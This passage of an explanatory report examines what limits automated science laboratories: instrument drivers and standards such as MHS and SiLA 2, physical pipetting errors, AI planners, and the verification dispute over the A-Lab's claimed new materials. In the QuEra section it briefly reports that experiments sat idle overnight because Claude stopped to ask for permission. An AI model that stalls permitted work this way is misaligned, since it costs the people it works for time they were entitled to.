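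QuEra gave the problem to Claude on a test bench with about $0.7 million of equipment. noze describes four roles, each filled by a fresh copy of the model. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the recovery script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. This cycle ran hundreds of times overnight. The finished program, which runs without an AI model, reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance and makes only the adjustments that could help.

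Engineers then tested the program on seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, without giving it the type of disturbance. It recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds in the easier cases and about 10 to 14 seconds in the hardest. The five failures came from the same equipment problem, and the program correctly reported each one. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the program recovered it every time.

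The 700 trials are strong evidence that the new program works, but its improvement over QuEra's previous script is less certain. According to noze, the old script worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra does not give a success rate for it. noze says four specialists took several months to write the script, while QuEra says it took two to three weeks. It is unclear whether the old script faced the same disturbances as the new program.

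Claude also tuned the 12 settings that keep the laser steady. In 363 experiments over 16 hours, it cut the error signal from the 15.7 millivolts a specialist had achieved to 1.55. Because Claude had been told to improve this measure, QuEra also compared its settings with a fresh manual tune on a separate instrument. The two were indistinguishable over most of the range, but Claude's settings removed a disturbance near 220 kilohertz that the manual tune had left. An overall measure of the laser's spread in frequency fell from 58 to 21 kilohertz, a nearly threefold improvement, compared with tenfold for the error signal.

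Most of this is evidence that an agent can write good control software for one machine. Claude later did something that resembles porting when it found settings for a second wavelength in one night, a job that normally takes weeks. But it was working on the same laser system and could use what it had learned there, so a different laboratory's laser would be a harder test. QuEra's staff also had to correct the agent more than once when it pursued plausible but wrong ideas, and it could not diagnose hardware faults. Some experiments sat idle all night because Claude had stopped to ask for permission.

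#### Genentech

Genentech used MHS for the BCA assay, a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. Claude had to find the best pipetting speed for water and for a thicker solution of the protein albumin. It transferred dyed liquid, measured the colour and compared the results with an expert's transfers on the same plate. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for albumin. The error was about 11 times as high for albumin (0.181) as for water (0.016). Genentech's automation experts still considered both speeds reasonable for the equipment.

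Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect liquid, but it needed help with bubbles. Thick solutions foam easily, and bubbles change the volume the pipette draws up, interfere with the level sensor and distort the final reading. Claude treated the errors as software faults and retried in the same well with new settings, which stirred up more foam. Staff had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved it as an instruction for future runs.

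TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports Anthropic's statement that a Genentech scientist sent Claude a PDF of an experiment and that Claude then ran it autonomously. The statement covers one run, so it leaves open how often runs need an expert. The bubble problem is a reason for caution about cost estimates. All three machines had working drivers and accepted every command, so the integration was complete by the usual measure, but the experiment still needed someone who knew how protein solutions behave.

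### Language models as translators

Other groups use language models to translate between scientists and a laboratory's existing software. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2025), Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez used ChatGPT to help write control programs for laboratory instruments, then built agents that could operate instruments independently. They wanted to help researchers who cannot program. *RF Instrument Agent (RFIA)* (2026) applies natural-language control to radio-frequency instruments.

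*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) adds an AI agent to EOS, an existing orchestration program. A chemist can describe an experiment in ordinary language, check a diagram of the agent's version, run the experiment and ask questions about the results. The chemist can also start a series of experiments in which an algorithm looks for the best conditions, all without writing code or configuration files.

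Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built AutoLabs, an AI agent that turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples for battery research. PNNL (2026) says that automation allows 5 to 10 times more experiments than people could practically run by hand. That gain comes from the robot, and AutoLabs lets more people use it. R&D World calls the work a case study, although it reports that the team tested 20 versions of the agent ten times each.

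These systems make a laboratory easier to use, but only after somebody has connected it. EOS needs drivers for its instruments before an agent can plan with them, and AutoLabs writes for one robot whose manufacturer has already connected its parts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that in autonomous laboratories generally, language models add a flexible interface and access to knowledge but "inherit rather than replace" the engineering requirements. The review also cites a 2025 evaluation in *Nature Communications* in which models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably competent at laboratory work. The MHS pilots weaken the review's objection because their agents did some of the engineering.

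Language models may handle data formats better than they handle instruments. Fixed rules fail when a term's meaning depends on context, as in AnIML, but a language model can use the context to choose the likely meaning. If laboratory A's file has a column called "signal" and laboratory B's has one called "RFU", short for relative fluorescence units, a model can probably match them. A person can check the match once and turn it into a fixed conversion program, much as QuEra did with its laser script.

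No translator can restore information that nobody recorded. If laboratory B did not save the gain of its plate reader, a model could guess it from similar files, but the record would then look complete, which is arguably worse than leaving the field blank.

### Robots that use instruments as people do

A robot could avoid much of the software problem by loading the sample into an instrument, pressing the buttons and reading the display through a camera. Manufacturers built most instruments for human operators, so in principle one capable robot could use all of them without anyone waiting for a programming interface. The mobile robot at Liverpool did part of this job as it moved around a laboratory it shared with people.

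This approach replaces the driver with physical work, which has its own difficulties. The robot needs to know where each button and door is, and how to grip each kind of container. A number on a display also lacks the settings and calibration that a data file might include. And an arm that operates instruments has less time to carry samples. In laboratory A, the arm can move six plates an hour. If pressing buttons and reading screens adds 6 minutes to the 10 it spends on each plate, it can handle only 3.75 an hour. The arm then becomes the bottleneck, because the liquid handler can prepare four.

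Software can also operate an instrument through its on-screen program, as a person would. The driver for Carnegie Mellon's plate reader presumably worked this way, because the instrument had only an on-screen program. This method needs no extra robot and gives access to the instrument's own data files, but it can break when an update moves a button. It may be the more practical method for the many instruments that come with a computer.

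*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a laboratory can be highly integrated but mechanically limited, or dexterous but hard to connect to an agent. Better robots would mostly help with the mechanical limits, and coding agents with the connection. A laboratory that wants to run many kinds of experiment may need both.

### What cheap drivers would leave unsettled

MHS needs a device with a programming interface, and some equipment has none. Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add one. Alek Kemeny, who works on MHS at Anthropic, expects scientists will eventually buy devices that work with MHS immediately. In *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* (Forlini, 2026), he describes this as the ordinary process of adopting a standard. Several suppliers have started adding support, including Tecan for its Fluent liquid handlers and MBF Bioscience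 for ScanImage, which, according to Anthropic, runs microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories.

If MBF Bioscience writes one good driver for hundreds of laboratories, most of the saving will come from sharing that driver, as it would with SiLA 2. MHS therefore depends partly on the same cooperation from manufacturers that older standards have been slow to get. Its advantage is that laboratories don't have to wait for manufacturers, because an agent can write a driver in the meantime.

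The pilots also don't separate the effect of the standard from that of the agent. noze lists open SiLA 2 software in Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java, so a coding agent could write SiLA 2 drivers too. Anthropic says many developers already use its coding agent, Claude Code, with individual pieces of equipment. A fair test would have one agent integrate the same instruments with MHS, with SiLA 2 and with no standard. If all three took about the same time, agreement between manufacturers would matter little for building a laboratory. If MHS were much faster, much of the time saved would be due to the common form of its drivers, and the pilots would partly support the interoperability position.

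Nobody outside the preview could run this test at first, because Anthropic had not published the specification. On 29 August, noze found no official copy, and no independent test appears to have come out since.

A larger worry is that easily written drivers could produce a new kind of fragmentation. Suppose agents in laboratories A and B each write a driver for the same model of plate reader. One returns the raw fluorescence and the other subtracts the background first, but both label the result "fluorescence". Each driver works in its own laboratory. The difference appears only when somebody combines the data, and by then nobody in either laboratory may remember what its agent decided. Engineers had a reason to reuse one another's drivers when writing them by hand was slow. With agents, generating a new driver may be easier than finding out how an old one works.

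A difference like this could easily go unnoticed with software from Tetsuwan Scientific, another MHS partner. The software lets a scientist write "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes" without naming a centrifuge, then finds a suitable machine and converts the value to that machine's settings. But the force at a given speed depends on the rotor, so to reproduce the original conditions, the software would also need information about the original rotor, or the scientist would have to specify the force.

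MHS could reduce this problem if laboratories share their drivers and describe their measurements in the same way, but it could also become one more system to support. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes a library that connects agents to robots through MHS, Zenoh and AWS IoT. A software company can support several systems, and agents reduce the work, but supporting them all does not make their data mean the same thing.

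Safety rules may also discourage private drivers. New European machinery rules, which apply from 20 January 2027, cover safety functions that use AI. TNW argues that an MHS file that limits a robot arm's speed and angles could count as such a function. For high-risk categories, a manufacturer's own declaration of compliance would no longer be enough. This is a journalist's reading, and regulators may disagree. If it is right, a file that an agent can write in minutes could need an outside review, and laboratories would have a strong reason to use one that had already passed.

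Carnegie Mellon's researchers plan to publish their drivers. Another laboratory with the same liquid handler, plate reader and arm could then measure how much of the eight hours the drivers save and check whether it gets the same curve.

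## The case that physical work and unwritten skill are the limit

Scientists who see physical work as the limit expect many experiments to fail even if a common interface carried every command and reply perfectly. Powders stick, thick liquids cling to pipette tips, seals wear out, and a new lot of a reagent may behave differently from the last. Written procedures also leave out tacit knowledge, such as small adjustments the writer makes at the bench without thinking to mention them.

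Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* describes an extreme case, implanting a lens in a mouse's brain. The neuroscientist finds the site using landmarks on the skull that differ from one animal to the next. Grace Chahyadinata, who has done the operation hundreds of times at Harvard, struggled to explain to an undergraduate how she chooses the spot. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) also described relying on sight, touch and even smell. One preferred to leave laboratory work to people because a person who sees something fall on the floor knows it may be time to change gloves.

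But few laboratories are trying to automate mouse surgery. Pipetting is a fairer test, because it is the most common step in engineering biology and robots have done it for decades.

### The same command on two machines

Two laboratories can send their robots the same command, "dispense 5 microlitres", and get different volumes, even if both robots report success. Many robots pipette with a piston that pulls on a cushion of air, which draws up the liquid. A thick liquid enters the tip slowly, so a robot set up for water may lift the tip before all 5 microlitres have entered, and some of the liquid may then stay behind as a film inside the tip. *Engineering biology and automation*, a review, also lists the tip's material and fit, humidity, temperature and air pressure as influences on the volume. The robots may even use different pipetting modes. In forward mode a robot empties the tip completely,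 while in reverse mode, which suits thick or foaming liquids, it draws up extra and keeps the excess.

Calibration can correct much of this once somebody has found the error. *Pitfalls and Inherent Biases in Liquid Handling Robotics* (Hambidge, Corless and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two commercial robots that dispense with syringes and weigh the result on a built-in balance. One could draw a little air into the syringe after the liquid to stop drips, but the other could not do this inside the vial. After tuning, both dispensed water to within 0.5% by weight. But when one of them diluted amino acids, the concentrations differed by up to 10% from those an analyst had prepared.

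The cause was the rubber seal on the vials. Both robots pushed the needle through it, and droplets stuck to the seal. The balance weighed this liquid although it never mixed with the sample, so the weight looked right but the concentration was wrong. The group changed the settings and had one robot remove the caps, which cut the bias to under 3.5%. That robot's results then agreed with certified values for all ten amino acids, and it needed an hour of an analyst's time instead of seven.

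This is encouraging for automation, but the remedy depends on the liquid. Removing the cap caused less evaporation than piercing the seal when the liquid was water, but over seven times as much when it was acetonitrile, a common solvent. A laboratory that copied the improved procedure and changed only the solvent could introduce a new error.

Differences in dispensing can also change which drugs look promising. *Dispensing Processes Impact Apparent Biological Activity* (Ekins, Olechno and Williams, 2013) compared two sets of AstraZeneca's measurements of 14 compounds that block an enzyme. One set used pipette tips and serial dilution, and the other used a machine that ejects droplets straight from the stock with sound. The compounds appeared 1.5 to 276.5 times as potent with the sound-based machine, and the two sets correlated so poorly that chemists might have pursued different compounds.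 Olechno worked for the company that makes the machine. AstraZeneca changed both the dispenser and the dilution scheme, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Volume errors may not explain the whole gap, because plastic tips can also release chemicals that interfere with an assay.

### How a small error grows

In the earlier dose-response example, laboratory B's robot picked up 10% too little at every transfer. Much smaller errors also build up over a serial dilution. Suppose a robot makes tenfold dilutions by adding 5 microlitres of solution to 45 microlitres of clean liquid, six times in a row. If it delivers v microlitres instead of 5, the concentration after n steps is

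concentration = starting concentration × (v / (v + 45))ⁿ

Laboratory A's robot delivers exactly 5 microlitres and laboratory B's delivers 4.8, which is 4% too little. The error compounds over a serial dilution, so B's first dilution is 3.6% weaker than A's, its third 10.5% weaker and its sixth 20% weaker. Repeating the series on B's robot would produce the same error each time. If the robot instead made random errors of about 4% in each transfer, some would cancel, and the sixth dilution would typically be off by about 9%. Averaging repeats would reduce that further.

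Laboratories can keep dilution errors from accumulating by making every dilution directly from the stock. *Engineering biology and automation* reports that a popular step-by-step scheme introduced correlated errors at the London Biofoundry, a shared facility for automated biology. The team there preferred direct dilution because its errors were more predictable. But diluting a millionfold in one step requires either a very large volume of clean liquid or a droplet of stock far smaller than most pipettes can deliver.

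Real errors can be much larger than 4%. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that lets an AI agent run a Hamilton pipetting robot. VERID keeps a running model of every container, volume and tip, and simulates each set of steps before the robot performs them. The agent had to dilute food dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time. With the default settings, the concentration of three of the four dyes fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 at each step. If that held for all 11 steps, the last well would be between 24 and 51 times as concentrated as labelled.

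The agent noticed the problem in the absorbance readings and suspected poor mixing. A person then watched video from the side of the plate and found two causes. Dense dye was settling at the bottom of the well, where the robot drew its next sample, and some tips were partly blocked because they pressed against the well floor. The simulation had missed both because it tracks volumes and collisions, not how dye settles. Keeping the tips 1.5 mm above the floor and mixing across the height of the liquid brought the average dilution to between 1.92 and 1.99 times per step.

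In another experiment, the agent itself found the cause of an apparent fault. The robot's eight tips together were slightly too wide for a trough, so the agent mixed the dye with only seven. The eighth tip then appeared to deliver too little. When the agent repeated the test with a different tip left out, the apparent fault moved to that tip. The seven tips used for mixing had been carrying about 4.9 microlitres of extra dye on their inner walls, while the eighth had delivered the correct amount. People often describe this kind of reasoning as bench skill, so at least some bench skill is within an agent's reach when it has good records and can run its own tests.

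### What software and a camera can catch

Setty and colleagues built AEGIS to catch silent failures on the low-cost Opentrons OT-2. Before a run, a language model checks the pipetting program against 22 rules, such as changing tips between a DNA sample and a control that should contain no DNA. In a test on 24 programs, all five language models found all 13 planted mistakes. Each raised one to three false alarms with the rules and three to eight without them. Two programs from Opentrons' tutorials, which the group had counted as correct, turned out to reuse tips wrongly.

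During the run, a webcam records the pipette tip at four moments in each transfer. A statistical model trained only on normal transfers flags unusual ones. The group tested the model on recorded transfers made with the robot's larger pipette, including failures introduced on purpose.

| Planted failure | Caught |
|---|---|
| Only 25% of the liquid dispensed | 3 of 3 |
| Only 50% dispensed | 2 of 3 |
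| Only 75% dispensed | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispenses | 11 of 15 |
| Nothing dispensed | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 |
| All | 23 of 36 |

The model also flagged 6 of 10 normal transfers, so in live use a second AI model has to confirm a fault before the robot pauses. In live tests with red and yellow dye, AEGIS caught a partial dispense in three of five runs for each colour, and in all five when the second model checked every transfer. With water, it caught none of five, and one of five with the extra checks, because a clear liquid in a clear tip is nearly invisible from the side.

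The numbers are small, but the camera seems useful for gross failures and of little help with bias. It missed two of three transfers that were a quarter short, so it would almost certainly miss one that was 4% short. It did worse with the small pipette, which a laboratory would use for 5 microlitres, and caught only about 31% of failures. A better camera would help with small tips. For clear liquids, Setty and colleagues propose looking down at the plate after the run to measure what arrived.

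### When people step in

Some faults stop the robot until somebody fixes them. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes how a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of powder can halt work at night at Berkeley's A-Lab. A graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from bed and looks through the laboratory's cameras. Early on, the group had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

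The error rates the Berkeley group published with its control software imply about 250 errors in grinding and X-ray diffraction together. If those tasks cover the year and a half in which the A-Lab made its 3,500 samples, that is roughly one error every two days, not counting other kinds of task. Only about 1% of the tasks failed completely, so the laboratory lost little output as long as somebody was available to help. Faults like these limit how long a laboratory can run unattended more than how much it produces.

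Google's system also needs people. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* ("Design, experiment and error correction, all on its own"; 张, 2026) reports that Google calls it a research prototype and that researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes automated fault recovery as still immature across the field.

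Automation can also change which part of the work needs bench skill. In interviews for *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026), scientists described losing the cues they normally notice while an experiment is running. They had to use the machines' logs to work out afterwards what had gone wrong, and they still needed bench experience to interpret the logs.

None of this prevents large-scale automated work. Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model and the robots of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months, about 165 a day, and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Ginkgo's founders say people are still needed to supply the right questions and constraints. Physical work evidently didn't prevent experimentation at this scale, but Ginkgo had already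 built a laboratory around robots and was repeating one kind of experiment.

### Experiments the apparatus cannot do

A laboratory that runs one kind of experiment well may be unable to run another. In their 2026 roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that hardware has advanced more slowly than the software around it. Robots, sample handling and experimental set-ups remain rigid. If software cannot rearrange the apparatus, an AI agent can only choose among the experiments that the existing set-up allows. This is acceptable for finding the best settings for a known process, but it seriously restricts open-ended discovery.

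In Argonne's colour-mixing experiment, for example, the planner can request any mixture of the available liquids, but it cannot have one heated or replaced with a powder because no machine in the set-up can do either. A common command language would not change that. The roadmap therefore makes reconfigurable hardware a separate priority and warns that neutral software interfaces "deliver little" without it. The argument carries some weight because its proponents have campaigned for common interfaces, but they do not measure how much research rigid hardware prevents.

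More dexterous robots could loosen this restriction. Nautilus cites an estimate that scientists use 8,000 to 10,000 distinct instruments, of which only a few hundred have been automated. Michelle Lee, the founder of the robotics company Medra AI, wants general-purpose robots to operate ordinary instruments. She says an automated centrifuge costs about $80,000 and a normal one $2,000.

Roboticists disagree about how soon this will work. Ken Goldberg of Berkeley thinks the field is "not even close" to human dexterity, and Lee herself expects full dexterity to take five to ten years. But in late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence got robots to turn a sock inside out, use a key and spread peanut butter, with only standard cameras and simple grippers. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who set these tasks, had expected some to take a year or more, but the company finished them in three months.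 If cameras are enough, progress may depend mostly on collecting more examples. But Nathan Lepora of the University of Bristol doubts that robots can do without touch, and some vision-based robot policies have failed at a second site. A dilution series also requires more precision than spreading peanut butter.

In *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*, an essay based on conversations with people in the field, Mahajan (2026) argues that most laboratory procedures can be automated but often aren't worth automating. On that view, dexterity matters less than whether a laboratory will repeat a procedure often enough to recover the cost of automating it.

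### How much could be written down

People who stress interoperability can reply that much of this difficulty comes from incomplete descriptions of procedures. Google's team struggled to find the right pipetting height, but once they had it, they could write it into a procedure as 1.5 mm. Genentech likewise saved its advice about foaming samples as an instruction for later runs. An interface could require the pipetting mode, tip type, heights and speeds along with the volume. Ekins and colleagues asked in 2013 for public databases to record how each compound had been dispensed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) goes further and recommends that every automated action return evidence that it worked, not just confirmation that the software sent the command.

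Some physical errors can also be estimated from data. In the calibration trials across 244 laboratories, Beal and colleagues' model fitted the dilution measurements notably better when it allowed for systematic pipetting error. With a suitable reference solution, laboratory B could detect its 4% bias in the same way and correct for it.

Google also tested whether an agent could pass on what it had learned. One agent had to identify dye mixtures and wrote notes about the camera's limits and how unreliable small volumes were. Its successor used the notes and reached an error score of 58, against the first agent's 307. But the successor had different mixtures to identify. In a parallel test where each agent had only one attempt, the agent with notes did slightly worse, scoring 162 against 142. These results make it plausible that written experience helps, but they don't show by how much.

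Better descriptions have limits, though. The chemical language XDL already turns published procedures into instructions a robot can run, but *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that deploying such systems still takes substantial engineering beyond the written procedure. One reason is that people rarely record a detail before they know it matters. For example, Hambidge and colleagues could have documented every syringe setting and still left out the droplets on the seal.

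Many of the values are also correct for only one set of equipment. Laboratories can copy a driver for the same model of robot, but each has to calibrate its own machine, and recalibrate it as parts wear. At the London Biofoundry, the age of the test solution strongly affected the results, so even a complete record from last month would not describe today's sample, and Laboratory B would have to measure it again. When a rack jams, B's staff can read how to free it, but a person or a capable robot still has to do the work.

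## The case that choosing experiments and checking results are the limit

Some people think planning is the limit. They would rather waste fewer runs than run machines faster, because a better planner saves runs on any equipment, including equipment that will never connect to another laboratory's. Others think software already proposes experiments and materials well enough, and that the limit is establishing whether a result is true and new. On either view, connecting more laboratories would do little by itself.

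### How a planner picks the next experiment

Many planners in self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. The planner fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested condition, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty, which is small near conditions the laboratory has already tried and large far from them. The planner then scores each condition. A common score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which the next result would beat the best one so far, with any result that falls short counted as zero:

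EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ its uncertainty and b the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

Suppose a chemist's best yield so far is 70% and the model makes these invented predictions for three temperatures:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
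|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 60% | 5 points | 0.04 points |
| 80 °C | 72% | 2 points | 2.17 points |
| 110 °C | 66% | 10 points | 2.30 points |

The planner picks 110 °C. The predicted yield is lower there than at 80 °C, but the large uncertainty leaves a fair chance of a much higher yield. If the experiment gives a 64% yield, the uncertainty at 110 °C shrinks and the planner will probably try 80 °C next.

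### How many experiments planners save

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected measurements of how much this helps. Their main figure is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the planner needs. The factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be larger in searches with more variables. At the median, a search that takes 60 experiments with the reference method takes 10 with a planner, so a laboratory without a planner would need six times the capacity to get the same result as quickly.

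However, the reference method was usually random sampling, and few scientists choose experiments at random. The review includes two comparisons with people. In the first, a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the planner needed 10. The second used existing data on a reaction with ten variables. Fifty expert chemists got 15% higher yields over the first five experiments, but the planner had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists did.

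Most of the 33 factors in the review's table also come from replayed data or computer models, and only seven come from new physical experiments. Those seven have a higher median, 18, but researchers may be more likely to publish a large saving than a small one.

A planner can also reach a good result much sooner without ending up with a much better one. In a search for tough printed structures, a planner needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search, but with the same number of experiments its best structure was only about 1.2 times as good. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage in quality usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines, because a laboratory that tests enough of the possibilities will find the good ones whatever order it tests them in. A good planner is therefore more valuable when experiments are expensive.

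Whether planning is the bottleneck depends on how much a better planner would add for a laboratory that already has one. Six of the factors in the table compare two planners, and they range from 1.4 to 20. In one case, researchers gave the planner results from a computer simulation before the first experiment, which cut the number of experiments tenfold. This suggests that planners can still improve, especially if they can use what scientists already know.

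### Language models as planners

Language models are an obvious way to supply that knowledge. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) tried this at Berkeley with a new version of the A-Lab inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox. They searched for lithium compounds that conduct ions well enough for solid-state batteries. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, looked for odd results, proposed explanations and designed experiments to test them. Another looked for trends across many samples and applied them to untried combinations of metals. After the 289th sample, the second agent began choosing from 40 candidates that Bayesian optimisation had suggested.

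The laboratory made 352 samples and covered 72% of the 171 possible pairs among 19 metals. The number of samples with both good conductivity and high purity rose from one in the first 75 that the agents proposed (1.33%) to four in the last 75 (5.33%). If the agents had not improved, five successes would still favour the later group at least this strongly about 18% of the time. Most of the last 75 samples also came after Bayesian optimisation was added, so any real improvement may not be due to the language models.

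The equipment also limits a planner's choices. In this laboratory a heating cycle takes about 21 hours on average, and each of the two furnaces can heat up to six samples at once, but only if they all need the same heating programme. A planner that chose a different temperature for every sample would cut output from 12 samples per cycle to two, a sixfold drop that would cancel the median saving in Adesiji and colleagues' review.

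Agents can also plan from calculations before anybody does an experiment. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, connected Anthropic's Claude Code to their database of about 15 million calculations on crystals. They asked it for a material that nobody had tried in a solar cell, made of common, non-toxic elements. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, the agent searched the database, rejected its first choice because the synthesis would release too little energy to give an ordered crystal, and chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus. With only web search, it proposed materials that the literature already discussed. This is a single run, but it suggests that good planning depends partly on access to other people's data.

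At that speed, one agent could make more than 300 proposals a day. Pires and colleagues point out that mathematicians can check an AI system's proof with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step, but materials scientists have no equivalent. Testing a single synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work.

### Why the AISLE researchers turned to verification

The AISLE researchers blamed fragmentation in 2025, but by July 2026 their emphasis had changed. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote, "Producing a candidate discovery is no longer the hard part. Verifying it is." They still want common interfaces but warn that connecting laboratories without better checks would amplify errors, because one laboratory's agents would use another's results.

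Part of the argument is about language models. The same model can make different choices on the same task, which makes a run hard to repeat, and it writes just as fluently whether or not a result or citation is real. Novelty is also hard to establish. A material can look new only because it is missing from a database, and a model can appear to predict a material that was already in its training data. A long campaign spread over several facilities and agents is also much harder to check than a single result.

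The roadmap supports this with examples and benchmarks of AI agents, but does not count the candidate discoveries waiting to be checked. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many would survive checking. The researchers chose 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the elements together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Only four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before.

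Ten of the others formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal. The databases give each element its own positions in the crystal, but in a real sample two elements often share positions at random. Chemists may already know the disordered version, in which case the laboratory has not made a new material.

Better selection could avoid some of these failures. A model that estimates the risk of disorder from the chemical formula alone gave all four new structures a risk of 20% or less, and gave several of the disordered ones more than 80%. But some compounds with a risk of about 1% broke up into mixtures of known materials. Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe an earlier study that kept to one well-understood chemical family, where 15 of 16 attempted compounds formed as predicted. The comparison is rough because the chemistry was different, but it supports putting planning first, because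 a laboratory that chooses its targets well has fewer false leads to check.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute over verification concerns the original A-Lab. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days.

The targets came from computer predictions. For each one, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. After the robots made a sample and measured its X-ray pattern, software estimated whether the target made up more than half of the sample. If not, a planning algorithm used the intermediate products to look for a better route. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first recipes led to intermediates that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive the final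 reaction. The algorithm found a route that left 77, which raised the yield by about 70%.

The weak point was reading the X-ray patterns. The standard method, Rietveld refinement, calculates the pattern a proposed crystal would produce and adjusts the crystal's details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit means the proposed crystal could be in the sample, but a known material might fit just as well. Szymanski and colleagues had trained their refinement software on eight patterns, all from samples of the same compound, and rewarded it for reducing the misfit.

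#### The criticism

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, went through the A-Lab's results by hand and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that it had not discovered any new materials. They found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds they counted as full successes in the original article, and some compounds had more than one problem.

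| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

One example is a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, which the Berkeley group obtained after regrinding and reheating a failed sample by hand. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak near 21.1 degrees, but that peak was missing. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also suggested that the two metals were randomly mixed. The unit measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and it shrinks almost linearly as nickel replaces magnesium. The reported value of 4.203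 corresponds to a mixture in which about a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel, as expected from the recipe. The sample was therefore probably a mixed oxide that chemists had studied for years.

X-rays cannot always distinguish ordered crystals from disordered ones. For an oxide of lead, antimony and tin, the two give almost identical patterns because tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons. Leeman and colleagues fit the measured pattern with two known materials, one related to the pigment Naples yellow, and saw no reason to assume a new one.

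#### The correction

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the remaining 40 successes and judging four inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58 targets) to 63% (36 of 57).

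The corrected article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Di Gianluca and colleagues count a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before, so their result is not comparable with the A-Lab's 63%. Only three of their 34 targets meet both conditions. A fourth new structure fails because it differed from the predicted one and its composition had appeared in a 1974 study. The correction drops the claim that the A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials, but keeps the claim that its robots made most of the materials the software specified. Leeman and colleagues had considered many of the fits too poor to support even the claim that remains, though independent reviewers have since assessed the new analysis.

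The robots finished in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues posted a first version of their criticism 40 days after the article appeared, and the correction took more than two years. In the meantime, *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* (2025) repeated the figure of 41 out of 58 without mentioning the dispute. Much of the delay probably came from argument and journal procedure, which a faster laboratory would not have shortened.

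Even without a dispute, checking can become the bottleneck. If an expert needed two days to examine each compound, checking the A-Lab's 41 compounds would take 82 days, almost five times as long as the robots took to make them. Faster robots or better-connected instruments would then only lengthen the queue of compounds to check. Software that read X-ray patterns reliably would shorten it, and Leeman and colleagues name such software as one of the main improvements the field needs.

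### Has a system made a discovery by itself?

In their July 2026 roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote that no system had yet made a new discovery and confirmed it experimentally from start to finish. AI agents had designed small antibody-like proteins that bound to variants of the COVID-19 virus, and had proposed new uses for existing drugs that laboratory tests supported, but people had chosen the problems and run the experiments. The A-Lab ran its own experiments, but its claim to novelty did not hold up. Other systems had gone from an idea to a finished paper without human help, but only in computational research.

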